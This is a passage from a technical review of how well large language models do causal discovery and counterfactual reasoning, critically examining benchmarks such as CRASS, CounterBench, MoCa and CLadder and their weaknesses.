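Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, argue that researchers should not use a model's causal judgements as priors at all. They reason that traditional methods for adding background knowledge assume it is reliable, so adding a model's unreliable judgements voids the guarantees that make the algorithms trustworthy.

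This is true of the hybrid of PC and GPT-4. If GPT-4 proposes a false arrow, the program keeps it no matter how much data shows that the two variables are independent. Wu and colleagues similarly point out that when a method subtracts a prior term from a test statistic, the result may no longer follow the distribution that the test assumes, so the test's error rate is unknown.

Their objections to adding a prior to a score are weaker. They argue that it is mathematically incorrect to add the prior to the fit to the data because the two belong to different probability spaces and have different scales. But Bayes' theorem adds these two quantities, and the data should gain influence as the sample grows. The objection does apply to methods that use an arbitrary bonus instead of a probability. They also point out that a prior can prevent algorithms from scoring each variable and its direct causes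 separately, which many do to save time. This is true of a prior about chains of causes, but not of one about individual arrows.

In an experiment on 14 standard graphs, the combined score rejected only a small share of GPT-4's wrong claims. Editing the background information in the prompt reduced the number of wrong claims but did not make the score much better at rejecting them. This would be expected if many of the errors were about causal directions that could not be determined from the data.

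Wu and colleagues propose using a language model to guide an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of causal graphs, changes and combines them, and selects those with the best scores on the data. The model suggests which arrows to add or remove, how to combine two graphs and how to break loops. On ten standard graphs with 1,000 rows of data each, GPT-4's suggestions worked better than random changes, while those from GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 worked about as well as random changes.

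The language model's output still affects the final graph. Before the search begins, the model excludes pairs of variables that it rates as very unlikely to be causally related, so the algorithm cannot add an arrow between them even if the data support one. The model's suggestions also influence which graph the search reaches first, which can determine the result when several graphs tie for the best score.

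PC's guarantee would still hold if a language model were used only to orient the lines that PC leaves without a direction, as long as the model created no loops or new colliders. The guarantee doesn't cover the direction of those lines. The model's mistakes would still affect anyone who used the graph, but they would not override anything PC had learned from the data.

### Checking the model's claims against the data

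Two methods from 2026 use a model's judgements but limit when they count. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* asks a model five times which arrows a graph should and should not contain, and keeps only the claims that appear in all five answers. The model can set the direction of a line that the data support, but it cannot add a line. The method also checks whether the results of the independence tests are consistent with one another, and drops the weakest until they are. In the education and race example, this removes the incorrect result and recovers the correct graph.

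The main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model from Google, with 5,000 rows of artificial data for each graph. Developers have released much stronger models since. The average F1 scores on newly built graphs were:

| Variables | LLM alone | PC variant | PC variant + LLM | Consistency method | Consistency method + LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
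| 15 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The model's claims helped both algorithms, most of all on small graphs. But adding consistency checks improved little on the simpler combination with PC, and gave slightly worse results on the largest graphs. One reason is that relying on the data sometimes meant wrongly removing a line that the model could have oriented correctly.

Data also can't always override the model's claims, because once the method accepts a direction, it keeps that direction fixed and drops any conflicting test results. When the claims were poor and the evidence from the data was strong, adding the claims lowered F1 by 0.122 on average. The model's input included variable descriptions written by another model with access to the true graph, so its claims may have been better than they would be in practice. With variable names alone, the largest average drop in F1 was only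 0.013.

Tench and Demeester's program has eight statistical algorithms vote and asks an expert, either a person or a language model, only when the algorithms disagree. It accepts a connection between two variables if most of the algorithms find it, and asks the expert if only some do. It also asks about the connection's direction unless at least 90% of the algorithms that found it agree. Their main results use a simulated expert that was correct 70% of the time about whether a connection exists and 90% of the time about its direction, which is roughly as accurate as the language models they tested.

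The method had a significantly better F1 score than PC in 25 of 27 settings with artificially corrupted data and in 18 of 26 with clean data. As the limit on questions rose from one for every four variables to two per variable, the method found more true arrows but also added more false ones, so average recall rose from 0.40 to 0.56 and precision fell from 0.84 to 0.66. F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.57, and removing the limit did not improve it further. The simulated expert's mistakes were partly random, whereas a real model may make the same mistake about many similar pairs of variables.

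None of these methods solves the problem of large graphs. *CausalSteward* (Tagliapietra, Marchioni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the variables into smaller groups. Language-model agents propose and criticise a graph for each group, consulting documents and a human expert, and a statistical algorithm looks for arrows they missed. The agents then merge the graphs and look for arrows between groups. Because the algorithm's role is to add arrows, the system relies largely on the agents and the human expert to catch false ones.

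## Everyday counterfactual questions

GPT-4's best-known counterfactual result is a score of 92% on CRASS, a multiple-choice test that Jörg Frohberg and Frank Binder published in 2022. Its questions are about everyday events and need no causal graph, data or arithmetic. The score comes from the 2023 Microsoft study, as does the 97% for telling cause from effect.

### How CRASS works

According to Wu and colleagues in *Causality for Large Language Models*, each item has a premise, a change to the premise, and three possible outcomes, one of them correct. They count 274 items, while Yu and colleagues count 275. In one item, a woman opens a treasure chest, and the model has to choose what would have happened if she had not. The correct answer is that the chest would have stayed closed.

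Here is an invented item of the same kind. A waiter drops a wine glass on a stone floor. What would have happened if he had dropped a napkin?

- The napkin would have shattered.
- The napkin would have landed in one piece.
- The glass would have shattered.

The third option repeats what probably happened in reality, so a model that ignores the change might choose it. The second is correct, and anyone who knows that cloth does not shatter can choose it. The first sentence of the item isn't necessary, because "What happens when a waiter drops a napkin on a stone floor?" is an ordinary prediction question with the same answer. The treasure chest item requires slightly more reasoning, because the reader has to infer that the chest was closed beforehand and that nobody else would have opened it.

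People score 98.2% on CRASS. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, scored more than 25% below people, so GPT-4's 92% was a large improvement. Yu and colleagues later ran the test on other models, with and without an instruction to reason step by step:

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 56.7% | 71.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.0% | 98.3% |
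| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 100% |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | 93.3% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 95.0% | – |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 96.7% | – |

All of these scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 60, so the researchers probably used 60 questions. If so, the margin of error for a score of 95% runs from about 86% to 98%, which is too wide to rank the top models. By early 2025, models did about as well as people on CRASS, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress. The questions have also been public since 2022, so later models may have seen them in training.

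### The three steps of a formal counterfactual

In Pearl's framework, answering a counterfactual question takes three steps. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a lawn sprinkler that runs only when the weather is sunny and the soil is dry. Suppose a lamp also lights up whenever the soil is dry. Today was cloudy, the lamp was on and the sprinkler stayed off. Would the sprinkler have run if the day had been sunny?

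1. *Abduction*: infer the background conditions from what actually happened. The lamp was on, so the soil was dry.
2. *Action*: set the cause to its imagined value and leave everything that does not depend on it unchanged. The weather is now sunny and the soil is still dry.
3. *Prediction*: recompute the outcome. The sprinkler would have run.

If the lamp had been off, the soil would have been moist, and the answer to the same question would be no. The answer therefore depends on evidence about this particular day. When the evidence fits several background conditions, the first step assigns them probabilities, as in the job-training example.

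Chen and colleagues wrote 1,200 yes-or-no questions about events with invented names, so that models can't rely on everyday knowledge. A shortened version might be: "Ziklo causes Trune, and Trune causes Blick. Would Blick occur if not Ziklo?" The real questions involve five to nine events, and some change several events at once. GPT-4o scored 95% on CRASS but only 52.8% on these questions, where guessing would get 50%. Prompts that led it through drawing the graph and formalising the question raised its score to 75.8%.

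Chen and colleagues also designed a prompt that takes a model through the three steps and has it check its work. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model from Google, scored 68% with an ordinary prompt and 89.9% with this one. The models could evidently do much of the reasoning when told how. The wording may also explain some of the low scores. The questions assume that an event cannot happen without its listed causes, but "Ziklo causes Trune" does not rule out other causes of Trune.

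This experiment tested no reasoning models. GPT-5.5's high score on CLadder suggests that newer models answer formal questions much better, although CLadder also includes questions that are not counterfactual.

### Necessary and sufficient causes in stories

Another kind of everyday causal question is whether one event in a short story caused another. An event is *necessary* for an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. It is *sufficient* if it would have produced the outcome whether or not the other causal events in the story had happened. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) counts every necessary event as an actual cause, along with some events that were not necessary.

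Unlike the job-training data, a story can state exactly how its outcome depends on each event, so necessity and sufficiency often have definite answers. Whether people would call the event a cause is less predictable, as three stories from Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, illustrate:

| Story | Event | Necessary? | Sufficient? | Did people call it a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
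| A motion detector goes off if anyone is in the room. Billy and Suzy arrive together. | Billy arrives | No | Yes | Split: 15 yes, 10 no |
| A computer deletes some spam if two people are logged in. Zoe logs in against the rules, and Alice logs in with permission. | Alice logs in | Yes | No | Yes |
| The top 20 students in a class get an A. Granger comes 20th without cheating, and the student in 21st place misses the grade she needs for medical school. | Granger's score | Yes | No | No |

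Alice's login and Granger's score were each necessary but not sufficient, yet most people called only Alice's login a cause. People's judgements must therefore depend on something besides necessity and sufficiency. Psychologists have studied several possible factors, including whether someone broke a rule, how normal the event was, and whether a person acted or failed to act.

The three stories come from *MoCa* (2023), a collection of 144 causal stories based on cognitive science experiments. Each story has yes-or-no answers from 25 people. Participants in some of the original experiments instead judged *to what extent* one thing caused another, so they did not have to choose between yes and no.

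On the yes-or-no version, Yu and colleagues report 61% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, 60% for o1 and 64% for o3-mini. Three graduate students with training in causal reasoning averaged 92%. That is an unusually high standard, because the participants themselves could have agreed with the majority at most 87% of the time on average. In 46 of the stories, no more than 15 of the 25 people gave the same answer, so average agreement on those stories was at most 60%. The 87% figure assumes that everyone agreed on all the others.

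Yu and colleagues also count some defensible answers as mistakes. In one story, Billy and Suzy have two batteries, and their car needs only one to start. A model said that Billy caused the car to start, and the researchers classified this as a logical error because his battery was not necessary. But 15 of 25 people said that Billy was a cause in the motion detector story, which has the same structure.

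Kazemi and colleagues used 142 of the MoCa stories and added a third answer, "ambiguous", for stories that divided people almost evenly. Gemini 2.0 Flash had to predict what most people would say. It scored 45%, compared with 33% for guessing, and got 44 of the 45 ambiguous stories wrong.

These labels are sensitive to chance. A 15–10 split counts as ambiguous, but 16–9 counts as a clear answer. If 60% of the whole population would say yes to a story, a new group of 25 people would produce the label "yes" about 42% of the time and "ambiguous" about 56% of the time. Even a perfect model of human judgement would therefore get some answers wrong.

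Kazemi and colleagues also included 58 direct questions about necessary or sufficient causes. They took these from the 2023 Microsoft study, which drew half of its scenarios from the philosophical literature and set the other half in an invented chemistry lab. Three experts then corrected ambiguous wording and changed six of the answers, so a model that matched every original answer would score only about 90% with the new key. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 71% on these questions, while guessing would score 50%.

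On the two kinds of question combined, the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 54% and 54.5%, about the same as GPT-4o's 54%. Across all 23 tasks in the benchmark, however, o3-mini averaged 54% and GPT-4o 22%. Careful reasoning can establish whether Granger's score was necessary, but not how 25 strangers voted, and 71% of the questions depend on such votes. The combined scores are therefore weak evidence on whether reasoning models are better at judging necessity and sufficiency. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

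### Premises that conflict with what a model knows

A CRASS question changes one event but not how the world works, so everyday knowledge leads to the right answer. If a question's premise contradicts that knowledge, a model has to ignore some of it and keep using the rest.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the usual rules of 11 tasks. For example, they asked models to add two-digit numbers in base 9. The sum 35 + 48 is 83 in ordinary arithmetic but 84 in base 9, because 5 + 8 makes one nine with four left over. Other tasks used a version of the programming language Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, or a chessboard with the knights and bishops swapped.

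A model could fail such a task because it misunderstood the new rule, so the researchers added simple comprehension checks, such as asking which number follows 28 in base 9 (the answer is 30). GPT-4 did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the ordinary versions. This suggests that it had learned some general methods along with habits that work only under the usual rules. Most of the tasks involve no causal question, so they are counterfactual only in the loose sense that they change a default rule.

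Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested causal questions directly. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 (Thinking), a reasoning model from August 2025, a causal statement and then asked whether one event causes another:

| Statement | Example of a question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with common knowledge: heavy rain causes flooding | Does heavy rain damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
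| Adds something new: heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables | Does heavy rain improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts common knowledge: heavy rain makes deserts expand | Does heavy rain help cacti grow? | About 50% |
| Is irrelevant: fatty food causes heart attacks | Does heavy rain cause flooding? | High, and nearly 100% for GPT-5 |

Guessing would get 50%, so both models failed when the statement contradicted what they had learned in training. Training GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised its accuracy on new information to about 90%, but its accuracy on contradictory statements improved only a little.

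The contradictory questions may not have clear answers, however. If heavy rain somehow made deserts expand, cacti would have more land to grow on, but the rain might still rot their roots. The expected answer is yes, which assumes that cacti still grow in deserts but that too much rain no longer harms them. A model might also reject the premise as false instead of reasoning from it. A score near 50% could therefore reflect disagreement about which facts to hold fixed as well as poor reasoning.

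Questions about logical validity avoid this problem. If all birds are made of stone and penguins are birds, it follows that penguins are made of stone, even though the conclusion is false. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) describes a set of 1,800 such arguments, half of them valid, for separating errors in logic from the influence of a model's existing beliefs.

Newer models still do worse with unfamiliar material. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about each of 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics. They then made versions with invented people, places, numbers and dates, keeping the structure of the text and the reasoning the same. When the correct answer depended on these details, all nine models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026), did worse on the invented versions. The largest drop for any kind of reasoning question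 was 15.7 percentage points, by a small open model.

When the models got an invented version wrong, they rarely gave the real-world answer, which suggests they weren't skipping the text and reciting the real facts. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, lost 7.0 points both on reasoning questions and on questions whose answers it only had to find in the text, so the drop isn't specific to reasoning. Unfamiliar names and numbers may make a text harder to process.

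*CRiT-QA* (2026) likewise reports lower scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions that require several steps of reasoning from a counterfactual premise. Those questions also contain misleading details, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the premise.

### Open-ended what-if questions

Historians and policy researchers ask open-ended what-if questions that have no single correct answer. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, collected 220 such questions from online forums and other public sources. One example is what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. One good answer might describe slower growth of the mobile internet, and another the devices people would have used instead.

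They scored each answer in two ways. First, GPT-5.4 divided the answer into causal links and checked whether the text clearly supported each one. Then it graded the answer against a list of requirements for that question, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two:

| Model | Science and technology | History and society | All questions |
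|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68 | 60 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63 | 55 | 59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 61 | 51 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60 | 51 | 55 |
| Qwen3-Max | 57 | 46 | 52 |
| GLM-5.1 | 55 | 48 | 52 |

The last column also includes 28 questions that combine the two subjects. All six models scored seven to ten points lower on history and society than on science and technology. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of tracing how institutions develop and how people react to one another.

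The first score measures whether an answer states its causal links clearly, not whether those links are true, so a well-explained but false mechanism can get full marks. GPT-5.5's score of 65 therefore doesn't mean that it got a third of the questions wrong. There is also no human score to compare it with. Human graders broadly agreed with GPT-5.4, with a correlation of 0.83 for the final score, but agreed more closely with one another (0.94).

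Wang and colleagues also looked for common faults in answers that scored below 60. The most frequent was a gap in the causal argument, where the model named a consequence without explaining how the change would lead to it. This affected 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 60–70% of the other five models'. Drifting from the premise was less common, affecting 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30–39% of the others'. Developers have since released stronger models.

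## Calculating interventions and counterfactuals from stated probabilities

CLadder, a benchmark that Zhijing Jin and other researchers released in 2023, consists of questions like the one about the effect of the job-training scheme. Each has only one correct answer because its causal graph and probabilities are known, whereas a question about a world without smartphones has many defensible answers. A program chooses a causal graph of yes-or-no variables, picks the probabilities, describes both in English and adds a question. It also calculates the correct answer, which is always yes or no.

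In 2026 Clarke and colleagues used the program to write 9,866 new questions. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 71.0% correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol got 93.5% and the slightly older GPT-5.5 got 94.7%, both with a medium amount of reasoning. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

Each CLadder question contains all the facts needed to answer it, so the benchmark measures whether a model can carry out a causal calculation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* points out that it doesn't test whether a model can judge if the evidence justifies a causal conclusion at all, which people constantly have to do in practice.

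### A CLadder item worked by hand

Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *RE-IMAGINE*, reprint an item about an alarm clock. Whether a husband sets the alarm affects whether his wife sets it, and both affect whether it rings. The chances that it rings are:

| | Wife does not set it | Wife sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Husband does not set it | 8% | 54% |
| Husband sets it | 41% | 86% |

The wife sets the alarm 74% of the time if her husband does not, and 24% of the time if he does. The question is whether the husband makes the alarm more likely to ring, leaving aside his influence through his wife. This is a *natural direct effect*. To calculate it, keep the wife's behaviour as it would be if her husband did nothing, and change only what he does:

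0.26 × (0.41 − 0.08) + 0.74 × (0.86 − 0.54) = 0.32

The answer is yes, though it would be no for a question about his influence through his wife. That *natural indirect effect* is negative, (0.24 − 0.74) × (0.54 − 0.08) = −0.23, because she sets the alarm less often when he does. Through both routes combined, his setting the alarm raises the chance that it rings from 42% to 52%.

CLadder's ten question types cover association, intervention and counterfactuals. The table shows how three systems did on each type in Clarke and colleagues' tests. The random forest is the simple classifier described at the start, which learned from features such as the question's length, its first, second and last probabilities, and whether it contains words like "increase".

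| Type | What it asks | Random forest | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect | Would setting X make Y more likely? | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Effect on the treated | For cases with X, would Y have been less likely without it? | 99% | 74% | 88% |
| Direct effect | Does X affect Y other than through a mediator? | 81% | 70% | 91% |
| Indirect effect | Does X affect Y through a mediator? | 82% | 64% | 94% |
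| Deterministic counterfactual | Under fixed rules, would Y have happened without X? | 49% | 67% | 93% |
| Marginal probability | Is Y more likely than not? | 94% | 63% | 99% |
| Correlation | Is Y more likely among cases with X? | 90% | 63% | 93% |
| Explaining away | Among cases with the same effect, does one cause make another less likely? | 92% | 73% | 98% |
| Collider bias | Does a correlation within a selected group mean that X affects Y? | 100% | 63% | 70% |
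| Backdoor adjustment | Is it right to compare all cases at once, or group by group? | 62% | 38% | 92% |

GPT-4 was already almost perfect on questions about average effects, so the progress since 2023 came from the other question types. The backdoor scores are imprecise because the set contains only 74 backdoor questions.

### When comparing two probabilities is enough

Clarke and colleagues found that the first two probabilities in a question about an average effect are almost always enough to answer it. A model only has to see which is larger and whether the question is about an increase or a decrease. The same method works for effects on the treated. Some of these questions contain as many as seven probabilities, but the last five hardly matter. Clarke and colleagues call this a superficial pattern that lets a model answer without any causal reasoning.

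In some questions, however, comparing the chance of Y with and without X is the correct calculation, because P(Y | do(X)) equals P(Y | X) when nothing confounds X and Y. A model also does not need to have seen CLadder to make this comparison. OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model that Clarke and colleagues consider unlikely to have seen the benchmark, scored 97% on questions about average effects but only 64% overall.

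The comparison can fail when there is a confounder. Take an invented question about a drug that doctors mostly give to the sickest patients:

| Patients | Share of all patients | Share who get the drug | Recover without it | Recover with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 50% | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| Severely ill | 50% | 80% | 30% | 40% |

Overall, 70% of patients without the drug recover, compared with 50% of patients with it. If those were the first two numbers in the question, comparing them would suggest that the drug does harm. Backdoor adjustment correctly shows that the drug helps, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65% of patients would recover if everyone got it and 55% would if nobody did.

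The result also depends on which numbers come first. If the question began with the recovery rates of mildly ill patients, 80% without the drug and 90% with it, comparing the first two numbers would give the right answer, but only because the drug helps both groups. If the drug instead lowered recovery among severely ill patients from 50% to 20%, the same comparison would still favour it, even though giving it to everyone would lower overall recovery from 65% to 55%.

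Clarke and colleagues do not count their questions by graph, so we don't know for what share of them the raw comparison is the right method. But it separates the yes and no answers almost perfectly, so very few of the questions can be like the one about the drug. This is a serious weakness in CLadder, because a model could score close to 100% on questions about average effects without adjusting for confounding. A high score doesn't show that a model ignored confounding, but a better test would use only questions in which the raw and adjusted comparisons give different answers.

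Clarke and colleagues also list graphs in which X and Y have a common effect and no other connection. X has no effect on Y in these graphs, whatever the probabilities, so questions about its average effect always have the same answer. Working this out from the graph is correct reasoning. The collider-bias questions are harder to defend. The answer is always no when the question is whether X affects Y and always yes when it is whether X does *not* affect Y, so a model that had learned only this rule would answer them all correctly.

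### Whether reasoning models use the shortcuts

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the best models most likely do well on CLadder because they saw its questions in training and learned their patterns. This is plausible, since the questions have been public since 2023 and many websites host copies. Clarke and colleagues also cite a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced text in the style of CLadder without being asked.

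Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on CLadder questions to see how exposure to such questions affects scores. The models scored between 52% and 64% before this training, all above 80% after 2,000 examples, and all above 94% after 16,000. A model with 3 billion parameters improved about as fast as one with 32 billion. They take this as a sign that the models were learning surface features, since they would expect larger models to learn reasoning faster.

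But the scores of the reasoning models do not look like those of a system that relies on the patterns the random forest found:

- On deterministic counterfactuals, the forest did no better than guessing. A second forest, which learned from a numerical summary of each question's wording and its probabilities instead, scored 52%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93% and GPT-5.5 scored 94%.
- On collider bias, where the pattern is simplest, the forest scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol only 70%.
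- On effects on the treated, the forest scored 99%, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored between 88% and 89%. Each of them must have disagreed with the forest on at least a tenth of the questions.

The models could still be using patterns that neither forest detected, but GPT-5.5 can't have been relying much on remembered questions or on what usually causes what. It scored between 94% and 95% on each of two published CLadder sets: a "hard" set that reverses the usual direction of the effects, and an "anti-commonsense" set in which the causal relationships contradict everyday knowledge. It scored about the same on the newly written questions.

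Results were different for models that answered without reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84% overall in that mode, slightly below the forest's 87%. Clarke and colleagues also deleted single tokens, which are words or parts of words, from questions about marginal probability and ran each version 100 times on GPT-5.2. The model answered one question correctly every time, but almost never after they removed "hard" from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question with other variables correctly only 8% of the time.

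Careful calculation would not produce such unstable results. GPT-5.2 was probably answering without reasoning, because with a medium amount of reasoning it got 99% of the marginal questions right. These questions require a weighted average, P(Y) = P(Y | X = 0)P(X = 0) + P(Y | X = 1)P(X = 1), and a model that has to reply at once can't write out the steps.

### Removing and changing the facts in a question

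If a model calculates its answers, it should do worse when essential facts are missing. Clarke and colleagues removed the description of the causal graph, the statement that no other factors are involved, or both. Across five frontier models, accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Formally, most causal questions have no definite answer without the graph. But about a quarter of the questions are about marginal probabilities or correlations, which need no graph. In many others, a reader can guess the graph from the rest of the question. The alarm question still includes the chance that the alarm rings for each combination of what the husband and wife do, and the chance that the wife sets it given what her husband does. A reader would assume the same three arrows from those numbers. A model that fills in the obvious graph and then calculates should therefore show only a small drop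 in accuracy.

In a harsher test, Clarke and colleagues removed the first probability, the second probability or all the probabilities. Accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. They argue that accuracy should have dropped to 50% in all three cases, since nobody can calculate the answer from what is left.

That is too strict, because an educated guess can do better than chance. Suppose the question is whether a treatment makes recovery more likely, and the only remaining number is a 20% chance of recovery without it. If the missing number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, it will be higher than 20% four times out of five. If the same is true of both numbers, someone who always picks the more likely answer will be right 75% of the time.

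Some questions also never needed the probabilities. Deterministic counterfactuals rest on fixed rules, collider-bias answers depend on the wording, and the right method of adjustment depends on the graph. These questions make up 15% of the set, so a model that answered them all correctly and guessed at random on the rest would score 57%. With all the numbers removed, a model can also use the names of the variables, for instance by assuming that an alarm is more likely to ring if somebody sets it. That is a sensible guess rather than a calculation, and the models' scores don't show how often they guess when they have all the facts.

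Xu and colleagues added a sentence to some CLadder questions that replaced one of the stated probabilities. For example, the new sentence might suppose that the alarm has a 25% chance of ringing when nobody sets it, instead of 8%. The accuracy of the best models from three families (GPT, Llama and Phi) fell by about 20%. It fell less when the added probabilities were irrelevant to the question.

They interpret the fall as a sign that the models struggle to revise what they have just read. But the new sentence may often leave the answer unchanged. In the alarm question, it only shrinks the direct effect from 0.32 to 0.28, so the answer is still yes, and the answer to the other printed example doesn't change either. A model that ignored the sentence would have got both right. So part of the fall could come from confusion about two contradictory numbers. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier,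 and they were prompted to answer only "yes" or "no".

A yes-or-no answer reveals little about how a model reached it, so *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (2026) examines the formula that a model derives for each CLadder question. A program checks whether the formula is mathematically equivalent to the correct one, so a model gets credit for P(z)P(Y | X, z) even if the answer key has the two factors in the other order. This check found more correct answers than comparing the text or asking another model to judge. The four models tested were small and are now old, but it would be informative to run the same check on current models, because a model can't produce an adjustment formula just by comparing two numbers.

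### CounterBench

A model that has learned to reason about causes should also do well on similar questions from another source. Clarke and colleagues tested this with CounterBench, the set of 1,200 questions about events with invented names. The answer is yes for half the questions and no for the rest. There are five types of question, which change one event, change several at once, add one supposition to another, include an observed fact, or change an event that shares a cause with the outcome.

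One question has nine events, seven of which decide the answer. Nuv causes Druk. Plog happens if Druk does *not*, and causes Skrim. Either Skrim or Druk is enough to cause Zimb, which leads to Yurd and then to Wrox. The task is to decide whether Wrox would happen without Nuv. It would, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog happens and leads to Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and finally Wrox. Removing a cause usually removes its effects, so it is easy to answer no by mistake.

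Chen and colleagues, who built CounterBench, tried several prompts. One of them, CausalCoT, introduced with CLadder, tells a model to extract the graph, identify the type of question, write it as a formula and then solve it. On the Wrox question, a model following these steps overlooked the "not" and answered no. Chen and colleagues reviewed a sample of such errors and found that 86% came from mistakes in working through the consequences, rather than from misreading the graph or drawing the wrong conclusion at the end.

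Their own prompt, CoIn, takes a model through abduction, action and prediction, has it check its work, and includes solved examples. Accuracy rose a great deal in all but the oldest models:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | CausalCoT | CoIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 49% | 59% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 76% | 89% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 52% | 59% | 90% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68% | 71% | 90% |
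| DeepSeek-V3 | 52% | 74% | 92% |

Two PhD students with expertise in causal inference averaged 97.75% on 200 of the questions. CoIn also raised accuracy on CLadder's counterfactual questions from 64% to 79% in a test with two Gemini models.

In four of the five question types, GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question, which yields exactly 50% on a balanced test. Scores near 50% therefore don't necessarily mean that the models were guessing at random.

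Clarke and colleagues report that all the frontier models they tried scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench. Their appendix shows that this covers seven OpenAI models and none from other companies. Both ends of the range come from old models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The prompt asked for a one-word answer, and only two models also ran with reasoning:

| Model | Without reasoning | With medium reasoning |
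|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.3% | 52.1% |

These two results are the most important, and they are hard to explain. With reasoning, both models correctly answered more than 93% of CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, the questions most similar to CounterBench's. GPT-4o, a much older model, reached 89% on CounterBench when given clear instructions and examples. A lack of ability therefore seems an unlikely cause. The new models may instead have answered without the answer key's assumption that an event can't happen without its listed causes. CoIn's solved examples demonstrate this rule, but a bare question does not. Testing the new models with CoIn, or with one added sentence stating the rule, would show whether this is the reason.

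The random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench after training on CLadder. Clarke and colleagues use this to show how poorly the frontier models did, but it also means that CounterBench has surface patterns of its own. The forest cannot follow a chain of events, and it had scored only 49% on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals.

Before fine-tuning, the four open models all scored between 50% and 51% on CounterBench. After training on 4,000 CLadder examples, they scored between 59% and 72%. If OpenAI's models owed their CLadder scores to the same kind of exposure to CLadder examples, one would expect them to have gained on CounterBench too, but they did not. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the frontier models are probably not relying on the features that the forest and the fine-tuned models share. This weakens their case that learned patterns explain the high scores, although it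 doesn't show what does.

### Checking whether the parts fit together

Another test for reasoning is to ask about a whole causal chain and, separately, about its links, and check whether the answers agree. *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) uses a puzzle about a party where a host hands out sweets. Xinyu is happy if given at least seven sweets. Ara is happy if given at least seven or if Xinyu is happy. Similar rules connect six other guests, and every route from Xinyu to Yasmin passes through Celine and then Daphne.

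The quantity they measured is the *probability of necessity and sufficiency*, the chance that an outcome would happen with a cause and not without it, like the share of people in the job-training example who would owe a good wage to the training. In the puzzle, happiness never makes anyone else unhappy, and Maasch and colleagues prove that under this condition the probabilities multiply:

PNS(Xinyu → Yasmin) = PNS(Xinyu → Celine) × PNS(Celine → Daphne) × PNS(Daphne → Yasmin)

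If the three links had probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, Xinyu's happiness would decide Yasmin's in 20% of cases.

The researchers calculated these numbers from each model's answers to many questions instead of asking for them directly. They described how many sweets each guest received and asked whether, for example, Celine was happy. Then they asked again, telling the model to assume that Xinyu was happy regardless of the sweets. They repeated the calculation 1,000 times for each quantity and counted a model as correct if at least 90% of its estimates were within 10% of the true value. A model could also be wrong but consistent, for example if it overestimated the quantity for the whole chain and the product of the quantities for its links by the same amount.

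Of seven models, only OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, was both correct and consistent. None of the other six produced an acceptable estimate for the whole chain. GPT-4o came closest. After it had seen two worked examples, more than 95% of its estimates were acceptable when the researchers multiplied its answers about shorter stretches of the chain, but none were when they asked it directly about Xinyu and Yasmin. It could usually answer the questions about shorter stretches but could not combine the answers itself. In some answers it left out a cause, and in others it followed only part of the chain.

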